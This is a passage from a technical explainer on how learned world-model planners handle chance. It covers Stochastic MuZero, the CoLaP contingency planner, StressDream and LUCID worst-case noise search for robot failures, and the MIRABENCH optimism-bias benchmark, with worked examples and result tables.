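According to Schrittwieser, Stochastic MuZero did much better than MuZero in the game 2048. Synced's *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022) reports that it also did at least as well in the paper's tests as AlphaZero, a related program that plans with the true rules, so having to learn the odds seems not to have hurt its performance much.

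Schrittwieser describes the result as better than that of earlier agents that used the rules, but Guei lists a higher score for Wojciech Jaśkowski's earlier program. That program and Guei's own estimate the value of a board by summing numbers from large lookup tables of tile patterns. These tables take little compute to train and can learn from more than a trillion positions. Stochastic MuZero scored about 250,000 after 10 billion positions and 510,000 after 100 billion. Guei suspects that the gap comes mainly from the amount of training and from how the programs explore.

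In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero outperformed the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong program that knows the rules. GNU Backgammon looked three moves ahead and examined several million positions on average. Stochastic MuZero used a much smaller search and played better with more simulations. It also matched ordinary MuZero in Go, so allowing for chance did not weaken its play in a deterministic game.

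### When chance nodes give the wrong value

A chance node gives a reliable value only if its codes describe chance outcomes and not the agent's decisions. Suppose the recorded agent gambled half the time, and the codes cover both its choice and the outcome. The codes are then "safe" with probability 0.5, "win" with probability 0.1 and "lose" with probability 0.4, and their values are 1, 3 and 0. The correct value is 1, which the agent can get by playing safe. Sampling the codes gives 0.8, because it averages over a decision the agent controls, while selecting the best code gives 3, because it assumes the agent can choose to win.

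Stochastic MuZero largely avoids mixing the agent's choices with chance because each code covers a single step, and the afterstate already reflects the agent's move. Ozair and colleagues propose codes that cover several steps, which would reduce the computation needed for long plans, but leave them for future work. Such codes would also cover the agent's later moves, so a designer would again have to separate the agent's choices from chance.

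The codes also need accurate probabilities, which training can bias. Suppose a model of the gamble samples its own wins and losses, and training penalizes the squared difference between its reward and the real one. If the model samples a win with probability $q$, the average penalty is $1.8 + 5.4q$. This is lowest when the model never samples a win, although the true chance of winning is 0.2. Stochastic MuZero instead trains $\sigma$ to predict the codes that the encoder assigned to real outcomes. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) finds that MuZero's usual loss isn't enough to learn correct values with a stochastic model. A corrected loss reliably gave the smallest value errors in the paper's tests, except in deterministic problems.

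Even with perfect codes and probabilities, the search has to sample enough outcomes, as a planner with a scenario tree does. Chance also makes the tree much wider. A backgammon position has about 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls, so each turn multiplies the number of positions by about 420. Guei measured the effect of more search in 2048, using the true rules and a fixed method of evaluating boards. The average score rose from 423,140 with one simulation per move to 488,028 with 140 and 553,499 with 4,400.

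Stochastic MuZero learned nothing useful when trained with two to four simulations per move, started learning with 16 and did well with 50. Guei then combined it with Gumbel MuZero, which uses a different method to choose which of the agent's moves to test. The combined program learned with only two simulations, and one version scored 394,645 after training with three per move and playing with 50. Unlike Stochastic MuZero, the combined program did worse when trained with 16 or 50 simulations than with two to four. Guei suspects that the game's randomness is responsible but could not explain how.

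### Stochastic tree search in 2025 and 2026

Stochastic MuZero's approach remains the standard one for this family of programs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the way to extend MuZero to random environments. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a related algorithm, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, whose tree has the same alternating decision and chance nodes.

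*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) improves the backup for games with known rules. Its program also follows one randomly drawn outcome at a time, but it calculates the value of a chance node as the exact weighted average of all its outcomes. It would value the gamble at 0.6 from the first visit, whatever outcomes it drew. It also treats a move as a proven win only if every possible outcome wins. On average, the program did better than standard two-player expectimax search and several kinds of MCTS. The tests covered eight games, including backgammon, with 14,400 matches for each method and ten seconds per move.

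Planners with learned world models don't always use chance nodes. *PlanU* (2025), which applies tree search to language models, notes that standard MCTS assumes each action has one certain result. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses a learned model with random outcomes, but each node in its tree stands for a sequence of actions. The planner averages over fresh simulations from the starting state, so it can't select a lucky outcome. But it can't plan different responses to different outcomes either, so like other open-loop planners, it would undervalue the hall with a sign in the two-door problem.

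*WorldPlanner* (2025) plans robot movements with a learned visual model, and each branch of its search tree is a short simulated trajectory. The search selects branches by their scores plus an exploration bonus. If the same movement can turn out well or badly in the model, the good and bad results become separate branches, and the search returns more often to the good ones. In the gamble, it would favor the trajectories that end in a win, as a program that treats chance nodes as decision nodes would. The robot replans as it moves, so it can correct a plan that relied on luck if it can undo the failed movement.

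## A world-model planner facing irreversible accidents

Many recent world models predict a single future for each plan, so a planner that uses one can't choose a lucky outcome over an unlucky one. But if that single future is an average of the possible ones, it may not show an accident that happens half the time. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* with CoLaP, a planner they add to an existing model, LeWorldModel.

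### One future for each plan

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together on recorded images and actions. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes an embedding and an action and predicts the next embedding. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted embedding and the encoder's embedding of the actual next image, plus a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same embedding.

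The user specifies a goal with a picture, which the encoder turns into an embedding $z_g$. The planner runs the predictor through a candidate sequence of $H$ actions and scores the sequence by how far the last prediction $\hat{z}_H$ is from the goal:

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

The planner searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples random action sequences, keeps the best few and samples the next batch near them. The agent executes the first actions of the best plan and then replans. Planning takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with a model built on a large pretrained vision network.

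A network trained on squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. LeCun (2019) made this point in a lecture about video prediction, where the average of the possible futures is a blurry image. If two futures are equally likely, the prediction lies halfway between them, and *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) notes that this midpoint may match no valid future. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) warns that a rare failure can disappear from the average.

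This differs from certainty equivalence, which fixes the disturbance and then predicts a future that could really happen. LeWorldModel's predictor averages the futures themselves.

### When the average is enough

Planning on the mean is sometimes exactly right. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3, suppose the model represents a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The mean outcome of gambling is 0.2, which never occurs. But the reward is three times the outcome, so the planner values the gamble at 0.6, its true average reward.

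Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, give the general condition. An expectation model predicts only the average next state. If the value of a state $s'$ is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $w$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w^\top s'\,] = w^\top\, \mathbb{E}[s']$$

and planning with the average gives the same result as planning with the full distribution. An expectation model is also cheaper than one that predicts a whole distribution, and it avoids the random variation of one that draws samples.

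The planner must learn the values of states, though, not actions. In the two-door hall with a sign, the agent can always collect the prize of 2 after reading the sign, so both possible states are worth 2 and so is their average. But in the average state the sign points half to the left and half to the right, so each door is worth 1. A planner that uses action values would pick the best door in that state and value the hall at 1 instead of 2, before the entry fee.

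Squared distance isn't linear. For a random final embedding $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - z_g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[z] - z_g \rVert^2 + \text{total variance of } z$$

and LeWorldModel's score leaves out the last term. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, proves that this omission is harmless for quadratic costs and Gaussian noise if the agent's actions don't affect the size of the noise. Every plan then has the same variance, so the ranking doesn't change.

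A choice between a risky route and a safe one breaks this condition. Suppose a shortcut is equally likely to take the agent to the goal or leave it stuck 5 metres away, while a safe route leaves it 3 metres away after the same time. The shortcut's mean position is 2.5 metres from the goal, giving a squared distance of 6.25 against 9 for the safe route. The planner therefore takes the shortcut, even though its average squared distance is 12.5.

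### A walk across the ice

Chowdhury and colleagues count time in chunks of five actions. In their main example, the direct route to a goal takes 10 chunks but crosses a patch of ice. The agent falls through with probability 0.5 and is then stuck until the episode ends at 50 chunks. A detour takes 20. The expected time for the direct route is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$$

so the detour is better. Crossing would be worth the risk only if the chance of falling were below 25%.

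A planner given only the average result can't make this comparison reliably. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this with two environments that have the same mean prediction. In the first, stepping onto the direct route leads safely to a halfway state, and the agent reaches the goal in 10 chunks. In the second, the step is equally likely to lead to a successful crossing or a fall, and the average of those two embeddings equals the halfway state in the first environment. The detour takes 20 chunks in both. Avoiding the direct route loses 10 chunks in the first environment, and taking it loses 10 in the second. No scoring rule or amount of search can avoid both losses, because the planner receives the same information in both environments.

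The proof doesn't contradict the result about linear values. In the first environment, the halfway state is nine chunks from the goal, while a linear value would have to place it halfway between a successful crossing and a fall.

CoLaP leaves LeWorldModel's networks unchanged. It samples several futures for each plan, scores them by time instead of distance, and lets later actions depend on what the agent observes.

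### Sampled futures with shared noise

A small extra network takes LeWorldModel's prediction and random noise, and adds an offset to the prediction. Different noise gives a different next embedding, which goes back into the predictor for the following step. CoLaP draws eight futures for each plan this way.

The sampler trains on the energy score,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{z} - z \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{z} - \tilde{z}' \rVert$$

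where $z$ is the real next embedding and $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{z}'$ are two independent samples. The first term pulls the samples toward what happened, and the second rewards them for differing. If the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.5. Drawing 0 or 1 at random scores 0.25, which is better.

The researchers train the sampler on 5,000 episodes that were not used to train LeWorldModel. LeWorldModel can memorize outcomes from its own training data, so its errors there would make the world look too predictable. Half the sampler's training examples come from moments near a hazard. The researchers pick these moments using the simulator's record of positions, without looking at what happened next, so the selection doesn't distort the odds of each outcome. A robot outside a simulator would need another way to find such moments.

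The researchers used a simple classifier to check whether each embedding predicted from recorded moments near a hazard looked like an accident. In one case on the ice, two of the eight samples showed a fall, close to the real rate of 29%, while LeWorldModel's single prediction showed none. But the sampler doesn't receive the state or action behind a prediction, so if a safe action and a risky one led to the same average embedding, it would give both the same range of futures.

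As with scenario trees, the search can favor a plan just because its sampled futures were lucky. Suppose 100 of the candidate plans cross the ice, and each has its own eight random futures. A crossing looks better than the detour if at most one of its eight futures contains a fall. Each crossing has a 3.5% chance of this, so the chance that at least one of the 100 looks better is 97%.

CoLaP avoids this by using the same noise for every candidate in a round of search, a technique known as common random numbers. If a draw makes the ice break, it breaks for every plan that crosses at that moment. Crossing then looks better than the detour only when the shared draws are lucky, which happens 3.5% of the time no matter how many crossings the planner considers. CoLaP also draws new noise for each of its 15 rounds, so a lucky set lasts only one round. A plan can still gain by timing its crossing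 to suit the current draws, but it has to do well on average over all eight draws. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report a test of CoLaP without shared noise, so it is unknown how much the shared noise contributes to the results.

### Time instead of distance

Sampled futures don't help much if the score doesn't penalize a fall. An agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal is closer to it than one partway along the detour, but it will never arrive. CoLaP therefore learns a function $d(z, z')$ that estimates how many chunks it takes to get from one embedding to another.

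Chowdhury and colleagues show that the function has to be asymmetric. A fall takes at most one chunk, so a symmetric function would imply that a fallen agent could climb back onto the ice in at most one chunk and carry on to the goal.

Training pushes randomly chosen pairs of embeddings up to about 50 chunks apart, while keeping consecutive embeddings in a recording at most one chunk apart. Many recordings lead into a fall but none lead out, so no recorded path limits the estimated time from a fall to the goal, and training raises it toward 50 chunks. The function therefore learns which accidents are irreversible without anyone labeling them.

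CoLaP scores each future by adding the time spent during the plan to the estimated time still needed afterward, then averages the scores over the eight futures. A fall counts as losing the whole episode, weighted by how often it occurs.

CoLaP's estimates are still optimistic beyond the end of the plan. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, $d$ equals the fewest chunks between two states in the recorded transitions. For a route across the ice, $d$ is therefore the time a successful crossing takes, as in all-outcomes determinization, where the planner picks each action's result. CoLaP usually plans five chunks ahead, so it scores ice farther away as if it were safe. Replanning corrects this once the ice comes within range, unless the agent has already passed the turn to the detour.

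### Planning to look first

In a second example, two doors lead to a goal, each by a route of 10 chunks, and one door, chosen at random, is locked. An agent that tries the locked door needs another 8 chunks to reach the other one, so guessing takes 14 chunks on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 chunks, so the agent reaches the goal in 12. A planner restricted to one sequence of actions never checks, because it can't use the information.

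CoLaP searches over pairs of plans, a main plan and an alternative. Every future follows the main plan for one or two chunks. The program then splits the eight futures into two groups with similar embeddings, and each group continues with whichever plan has the lower total time. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the groups and $J_k$ is the time in future $k$, the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\min\Big\{\sum_{k \in G_j} J_k(\text{main}),\; \sum_{k \in G_j} J_k(\text{alternative})\Big\}$$

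The planner must make the same decision in futures that look alike, which approximates the non-anticipativity constraint in a scenario tree. With only eight futures, the alternative plan can seem useful by chance, as it did when a scenario tree branched on the weather. The agent executes two chunks of the main plan and then replans, so the alternative plan serves only to show the value of looking.

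### What each repair contributed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine tasks, with 50 episodes for each of four random seeds. Seven tasks included an irreversible accident, which happened in about half of typical crossings. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached its goal. "Sampling alone" uses sampled futures and the learned time but no branching.

| Task | LeWorldModel's planner | Sampling alone | CoLaP |
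|---|---|---|---|
| Walk near thin ice | 75.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Choose between a safe door and a cracked floor | 39.0 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Walk despite random pushes | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Find the unlocked door | 0.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| Move an arm past a narrow hazard | 60.5 | 79.0 | 92.0 |
| Move an arm past a wide hazard | 57.0 | 66.5 | 90.5 |
| Push a block near a pit | 37.5 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| Push a block while avoiding a pit | 46.0 | 44.5 | 50.5 |
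| Carry a cube near a hole | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **45.4** | **60.0** | **66.8** |

The 60.0% for sampling alone is probably too low. The paper states that this planner used eight futures, but its scores on four tasks are identical to those in a separate test with 32 futures. With eight futures, the planner averaged 88.9% on those tasks instead of 80.0%. Substituting those scores would raise its overall average to about 64%, so branching contributed less than the table suggests.

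The researchers then tried every combination of the three repairs on the same four tasks: the ice, the cracked floor and the two arm hazards. Without the hazards, a planner using one predicted future succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, so the accidents caused nearly all the failures.

| Scoring and branching | One predicted future | Eight sampled futures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, no branching | 55.4 | 61.9 |
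| Distance, with branching | 61.2 | 63.4 |
| Time, no branching | 67.9 | 88.9 |
| Time, with branching | 70.1 | 91.4 |

With both other repairs in place, sampling eight futures instead of one raised success from 70.1% to 91.4%. The gain was only 6.5 points when the planner scored distance instead of time, so the first two repairs depend on each other. A symmetric version of the learned time did no better than distance. Using 16 or 32 futures didn't improve on eight, which suggests that the remaining failures had little to do with the small sample.

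Extra computation barely helped the planner that predicts a single future. The researchers gave it 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans, so that it took as long as CoLaP. Its success rate across four tasks rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%. More search can find a better plan for the predicted future, but it can't account for an accident that the prediction has averaged away.

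CoLaP also did well when crossings failed more often than in training. The networks trained with a 50% failure rate. When the researchers raised it to 75%, CoLaP succeeded in 93.5% of episodes on the ice task, compared with 70.5% for the planner with one future.

### Where the repairs don't help

CoLaP lost to policies that choose actions without planning on all three tasks that involved moving an object. The best of these policies scored 42.0% with the block near the pit, 65.5% with the pusher near the pit and 32.5% with the cube. LeWorldModel's embedding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and matches the position of the arm. Even with the hole removed, the planner with one future fails every time.

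When the block was near the pit, CoLaP's caution made it succeed less often than LeWorldModel's planner. The safe route takes more than the five chunks that CoLaP plans ahead, so CoLaP avoided the pit but rarely completed the detour. LeWorldModel's planner instead pushed the block straight across.

Branching added only 2.5 points on average in the four-task test because the accidents come without warning, and once the agent observes a fall, no alternative can help. Branching matters when the agent can observe something useful before it commits. To test this without errors from the learned model, the researchers gave the planner the true simulator and the true time to the goal. On the locked-door task, branching raised success from 59% to 87%. The agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes with branching and never without it.

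### Planning for the average or the worst case

The idea of having a world model predict several possible futures is older than CoLaP. In a 2019 lecture, LeCun proposed using a latent variable to fix blurry predictions. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) explains how a planner could use such variables. The planner can sample them from a probability distribution or go through a set of values, then plan for the average or the worst case. LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote, has no such variable.

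The lecture also describes finding a latent variable by minimization to explain an outcome the system has already observed. If a planner also minimized over the latent variables for future outcomes while searching for actions, it would be planning as if it could choose how chance events turn out.

CoLaP scores plans by their average outcome over sampled futures. A more cautious variant, without branching, averaged only the worst quarter of those futures. It succeeded in 58.1% of episodes over the nine tasks, slightly less than sampling alone. A fall loses the rest of the episode, which already lowers a route's average score, so the extra caution did little to improve the choice of route.

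Huang's VJEPA, from January 2026, predicts a probability distribution over the next embedding $Z$. The planner looks for actions that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(Z_{t+k+1}, u_{t+k})\Big]$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step. Huang calls this formally equivalent to stochastic model predictive control. The objective does average over chance, but it optimizes a fixed sequence of actions. Like other open-loop planners, it would see no value in checking the switch.

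The planning algorithm in the paper doesn't fully carry out this objective. It samples one random future for each candidate plan and executes the plan with the lowest cost. On the ice, about half the crossings would seem to succeed, and the planner would pick one of those over the detour. Huang's text also describes averaging many futures for each plan, which would fix the problem given enough samples.

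A second version, Bayesian JEPA, multiplies the predicted distribution by another that favors states near the goal. This can reintroduce the error from control as inference, where assuming success changes the odds. If the second distribution gives winning ten times the weight of losing, a 20% chance of winning becomes 71%. Huang's gradient-based algorithm for this version instead follows the mean prediction, so it can hide risk as LeWorldModel can. The paper's only experiment tests whether the models ignore irrelevant noise in what they observe, so it doesn't show how well either planner works.

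A single Gaussian centered between crossing and falling puts much of its probability on states that can't occur. *MDN-VJEPA* uses a mixture of several distributions, which can keep a rare failure separate from the usual outcome. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) scores plans by how likely they make the goal rather than by the goal's distance from an average prediction. This score accurately reflects the chance of success if the model's probabilities are right, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a disastrous one.

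Sometimes a planner should seek out uncertain outcomes. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) trains a relative of LeWorldModel to generate several futures. Its planner adds up the squared distances to the goal and subtracts a bonus for variation among the predictions. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to find a fridge that it often couldn't see at first. When less than half the fridge was visible, the bonus raised success from one episode in six to five in six. When the fridge was almost fully visible, success fell from 21 of 22 episodes to 19.

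Like other exploration bonuses, this one is suitable only for uncertainty that the robot can resolve by looking. On the ice, the bonus would make crossing more attractive just because the outcome is uncertain.

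## Video world models that imagine too much success or search for failure

CoLaP draws the noise for its sampled futures at random, but the noise is another input to a network, so a program can search over it just as it searches over actions. Recent work on video world models, which predict what a robot's or car's cameras will see, deliberately searches over the noise to find possible accidents. Even without any search, these models can predict success too often, because most of the recordings they learn from show robots succeeding.

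### Whoever picks the noise picks the future

Many video world models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video step by step. With a deterministic sampler, no further chance enters along the way. If $h$ is the recent history, $a$ the planned actions and $\varepsilon$ the initial noise, the video is

$$v = f(h, a, \varepsilon)$$

The initial noise $\varepsilon$ therefore serves as the disturbance. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans spill in the videos generated from some values of $\varepsilon$ but not others. When a program draws $\varepsilon$ at random, each outcome appears as often as the model predicts. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) calls the initial noise a control variable because choosing it determines which video the model generates. The program running the model can make that choice, but the robot can't.

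If $C(v)$ is the cost of what happens in the video, the three basic planning rules are

$$\min_{a,\,\varepsilon} C(v) \qquad\qquad \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[C(v)] \qquad\qquad \min_a \max_{\varepsilon}\, C(v)$$

The left one uses joint optimization. It may drop the bag from high up, because with favorable noise the beans stay inside. The middle one averages over the noise, and the right one plans for the worst case.

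In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) tested joint optimization on a simulated car with faulty steering. The car moves at 1 metre per second and must avoid a disc with a 25 cm radius. It receives a steering command every 0.05 seconds, and in the version that Seo and colleagues describe, each command has a 20% chance of being reversed. Seo and Bajcsy's planner normally searches for the most harmful disturbance, but for this test they made it choose the most helpful one along with the action.

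The planner then judged which positions were safe almost as if the steering never failed. Measured against a car with perfect steering, its average accuracy on safe and unsafe positions was 96.6%, although its world model had learned only from cars with faulty steering. With a 20% chance of reversal per command, the steering works for 20 commands in a row (one second) only about 1.2% of the time. The world model had learned about the reversals, but the search could choose when they happened, which created an illusion of control.

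### Searching for an accident

StressDream, the method of Seo and colleagues, uses the worst-case rule. The hard part is the inner search for the most harmful noise. In Vista, a driving model, the noise consists of 921,600 numbers and generating one video takes a minute or two, so trying noise at random would be very slow. StressDream instead starts from one random draw and makes it more harmful step by step.

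The user describes the event to look for in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, then judges whether the event happens in the generated video. Its score is

$$C_{\text{event}} = \log p(\text{yes} \mid v) - \log p(\text{no} \mid v)$$

StressDream calculates how small changes to the video would raise this score. Finding the exact change to the noise would mean working backward through 50 denoising steps, so StressDream applies the direction calculated for the video directly to the noise. This is a crude approximation, but in a comparison on a robot model it raised the score while the exact calculation didn't. Seo and colleagues suspect the exact calculation failed because numerical errors build up over the 50 steps.

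Without limits, the search can find noise unlike anything the model received in training, and the video then shows impossible events, such as vehicles changing shape. StressDream therefore penalizes unusual noise. If $D$ is the number of values in the noise, a random draw almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{D}$, which is 960 for Vista. One part of the penalty is

$$C_{\text{length}} = -\big(\lVert \varepsilon \rVert - \sqrt{D}\,\big)^2$$

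Penalizing improbable values directly wouldn't work because it would favor setting every value to zero, which has the highest probability density but practically never resembles a random draw. Two further penalties discourage correlations between values and repeating patterns across the image.

Seo and colleagues tested these penalties on the car with faulty steering. They simulated each of 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering commands 10,000 times with random reversals. If the car hit the disc in any of these runs, they counted a crash as possible. StressDream found most of the possible crashes and raised few false alarms. Without the penalties, it raised many more false alarms. Taking the worst of ten random videos missed many possible crashes.

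The researchers then used Ctrl-World, a video model of a robot arm, on six tasks such as pouring coffee beans and putting an open bag into a container. They gave the model the first images and the actions from 100 recorded failures and checked whether its videos showed the failure. StressDream raised recall, the share of harmful outcomes found, from 54% to 94%.

It also predicted failure for some actions that had succeeded in the recordings. Seo and colleagues argue that these predictions aren't necessarily mistakes, because a risky movement may have succeeded by luck. But a single recording can't show whether such a prediction was justified.

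The researchers used the warnings to improve a robot policy, π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. They had 40 successful demonstrations of each task. They gave a demonstration a weight of 0.1 in training if StressDream could turn it into a failure, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task. On every task, it did better than a policy trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. Like ESPER's relabeling, the weighting reduces how much a policy learns from lucky successes.

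StressDream can find only accidents that its world model can represent. The original Vista had no collisions in its training data, and when the researchers steered it toward a crash, the other vehicle disappeared instead, so they first had to train it on recorded collisions. The search also stays close to its random starting point, so it can miss an accident that the model can generate. Sometimes the score rises without any meaningful change in the video. A search of 20 steps takes about half an hour with Vista, so the method suits testing and training better than decisions on the road.

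### Keeping the worst case plausible

Seo and Bajcsy's planner, LUCID, can work while a robot is moving, because it uses a smaller world model that predicts latent states instead of video. The model gives a probability distribution $p$ over the next latent state. A second network, trained to cause failures, replaces this with a worse distribution $q$, subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \le \epsilon$$

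This limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps $q$ close to $p$. A separate check discourages latent states that don't resemble the training data. To choose $\epsilon$, the researchers measured how much the model's predictions differed from recordings it hadn't trained on. For the car, they set the limit so that about 99% of new trajectories should stay within it at every step.

LUCID served as a safety filter. Another policy proposes each action, and the filter replaces it if, in the worst case, it would make failure unavoidable. The table shows how well several filters classified the car's positions as safe or unsafe, with either faulty steering or random pushes. A position counts as unsafe if the most harmful disturbances could force a crash despite the best steering.

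| Filter | Faulty steering: false alarms | Faulty steering: missed dangers | Random pushes: false alarms | Random pushes: missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over predicted futures | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Worst of 10 random futures | 5.7% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| LUCID, limit halved | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| LUCID, limit doubled | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
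| LUCID, no check for unfamiliar states | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |

With random pushes, halving the limit left more than a quarter of the dangers undetected, and doubling it made the filter reject most safe positions. When the filters controlled the car with faulty steering, it crashed in 3.8% of runs with LUCID and 11.4% with the averaging filter. This comparison somewhat favors LUCID, because the table measures accuracy against the worst case, which the averaging filter doesn't try to predict.

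Seo and Bajcsy also tested a real robot arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without flipping it. They changed the spatula's surface to vary the friction, which the robot couldn't observe. As a filter, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. In another test, the robot's policy proposed eight short action sequences at a time, and LUCID picked the one with the best worst case. Success rose from 35% to 70% over 20 trials, while choosing by the ordinary predictions gave no improvement.

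### When harm is possible but rare

Worst-case search can waste time because it gives a rare accident as much weight as a common one. Suppose a robot can put down a coffee bag quickly, in 10 seconds, or carefully, in 30. The quick way spills beans once in 1,000 tries, and cleaning them up takes ten minutes, so the quick way takes 10.6 seconds on average. A worst-case planner scores it at 610 seconds and chooses the careful way, which takes almost three times as long on average. The careful way would be faster on average only if the quick way spilled beans more than about 3% of the time.

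StressDream's penalties keep the noise typical, but they don't measure how much of the typical noise leads to a spill. Even if only one typical draw in a million does, the search may find it. To estimate the probability of a spill, a researcher would have to draw noise at random, and generating 1,000 videos with Vista would take 17 to 33 hours. The training method is less strict than the worst-case rule, since a demonstration that could fail still keeps a tenth of its weight.

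LUCID's limit takes probability into account, but only one step at a time. Making an outcome of probability $p$ certain requires a divergence of $-\log p$, which is also the penalty some classical planners assign for choosing that outcome. For a steering reversal with probability 0.2, this is 1.61. If the limit is at least that high, the disturbance can reverse the steering at every step, even though the chance of 20 reversals in a row is about one in 100 trillion. The classical planners' penalties would add up over those 20 steps, whereas LUCID's limit applies to each step separately.

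One of Seo and Bajcsy's simulations shows that this caution can leave tasks unfinished. A robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The researchers replayed 100 successful sequences of human commands, each under 20 combinations of friction, mass and bounciness. LUCID cut failures from 47% to 11%, but successes rose only from 33% to 34%. The share of attempts that neither failed nor finished in time grew from 20% to 55%.

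The replayed commands couldn't adapt after the filter intervened, which probably made this worse. When a learned policy that could react controlled the arm, LUCID raised success from 44% to 73%, and unfinished attempts grew only from 2% to 8%. Without the check for unfamiliar states, the arm never succeeded, because the filter predicted implausible failures.

### Success built into the training data

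A video model can also show too much success even without a search for good outcomes. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to datasets that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. The people who compile these datasets often remove the few failures. A model can then learn to show a cup being lifted after a gripper approaches it, largely regardless of whether the gripper closes.

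Yang and colleagues express this hypothesis as

$$p(v \mid o, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a)$$

where $o$ is the first image, $a$ is the actions and $v$ is the video. The first factor describes what usually follows such an image, and the second describes how much the actions change that. Suppose success usually follows the image 19 times as often as failure, and the actions point to failure by a factor of 10. The model still gives success odds of 1.9 to 1, or about 66%.

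To measure the problem, the researchers take actions that succeed and change them so that they should fail. They use six kinds of change:

- too little grip force
- releasing the object too early
- letting it slip while carrying it
- oscillating on contact
- tilting the wrist
- overshooting the object

If $a^-$ is a changed action sequence and $Y(v)$ is 1 when a video shows success and 0 otherwise, the optimism bias of a model is

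$$\mathrm{OB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(v)\,\big], \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid o, a^-)$$

averaged over scenes, goals and kinds of change. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always shows success scores 1. The benchmark reports $1 - \mathrm{OB}$ as a percentage, so a higher score is better.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations, half of which received the robot's motor commands and half a written description of the action. Vision-language models judged the videos and agreed with human experts on over 85% of a sample. In the table, "GR1" marks models with further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

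| Model | Input | Ordinary tasks completed | Resistance to optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | commands | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | commands | 68.0% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | commands | 54.0% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | text | 76.0% | 30.8% |
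| Wan 2.1, 14B | text | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | text | 92.0% | 56.4% |
| Happy Horse | text | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| WanX | text | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100.0% | 35.9% |

Larger models were no better at showing failure. DreamDojo's score fell from 48.7% to 12.8% between the small and large versions, and the scores of the two GR1 models that received commands also fell. Further training on mostly successful recordings made the small DreamDojo much better at ordinary tasks but halved its resistance to optimism bias. This fits the hypothesis about training data, though the researchers didn't test it directly by adding failures to the data.

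The models that received text generally did better, perhaps because a written instruction can state the failure outright. Kling completed every ordinary task but avoided optimism bias only 35.9% of the time, so a model's skill at ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it handles mistakes.

Nearly all the optimism bias scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so a difference of a few points means little. A poor model can also get a good score because its videos seldom show a recognizable success. The large DreamDojo, by contrast, completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, yet its score implies that it showed success for 87% of the actions that should fail. The benchmark checks whether the changed action still produces a video that matches the successful one, so a low score may partly mean that the model ignored the change.

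Removing failures from a dataset has much the same effect as conditioning on success. The earlier choice was between a safe reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3. If the recordings include every win but only one loss in ten, the gamble wins in 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, of the recorded attempts. A planner that uses control as inference changes the odds in this way while it plans, whereas here the people who compiled the data changed them before training.

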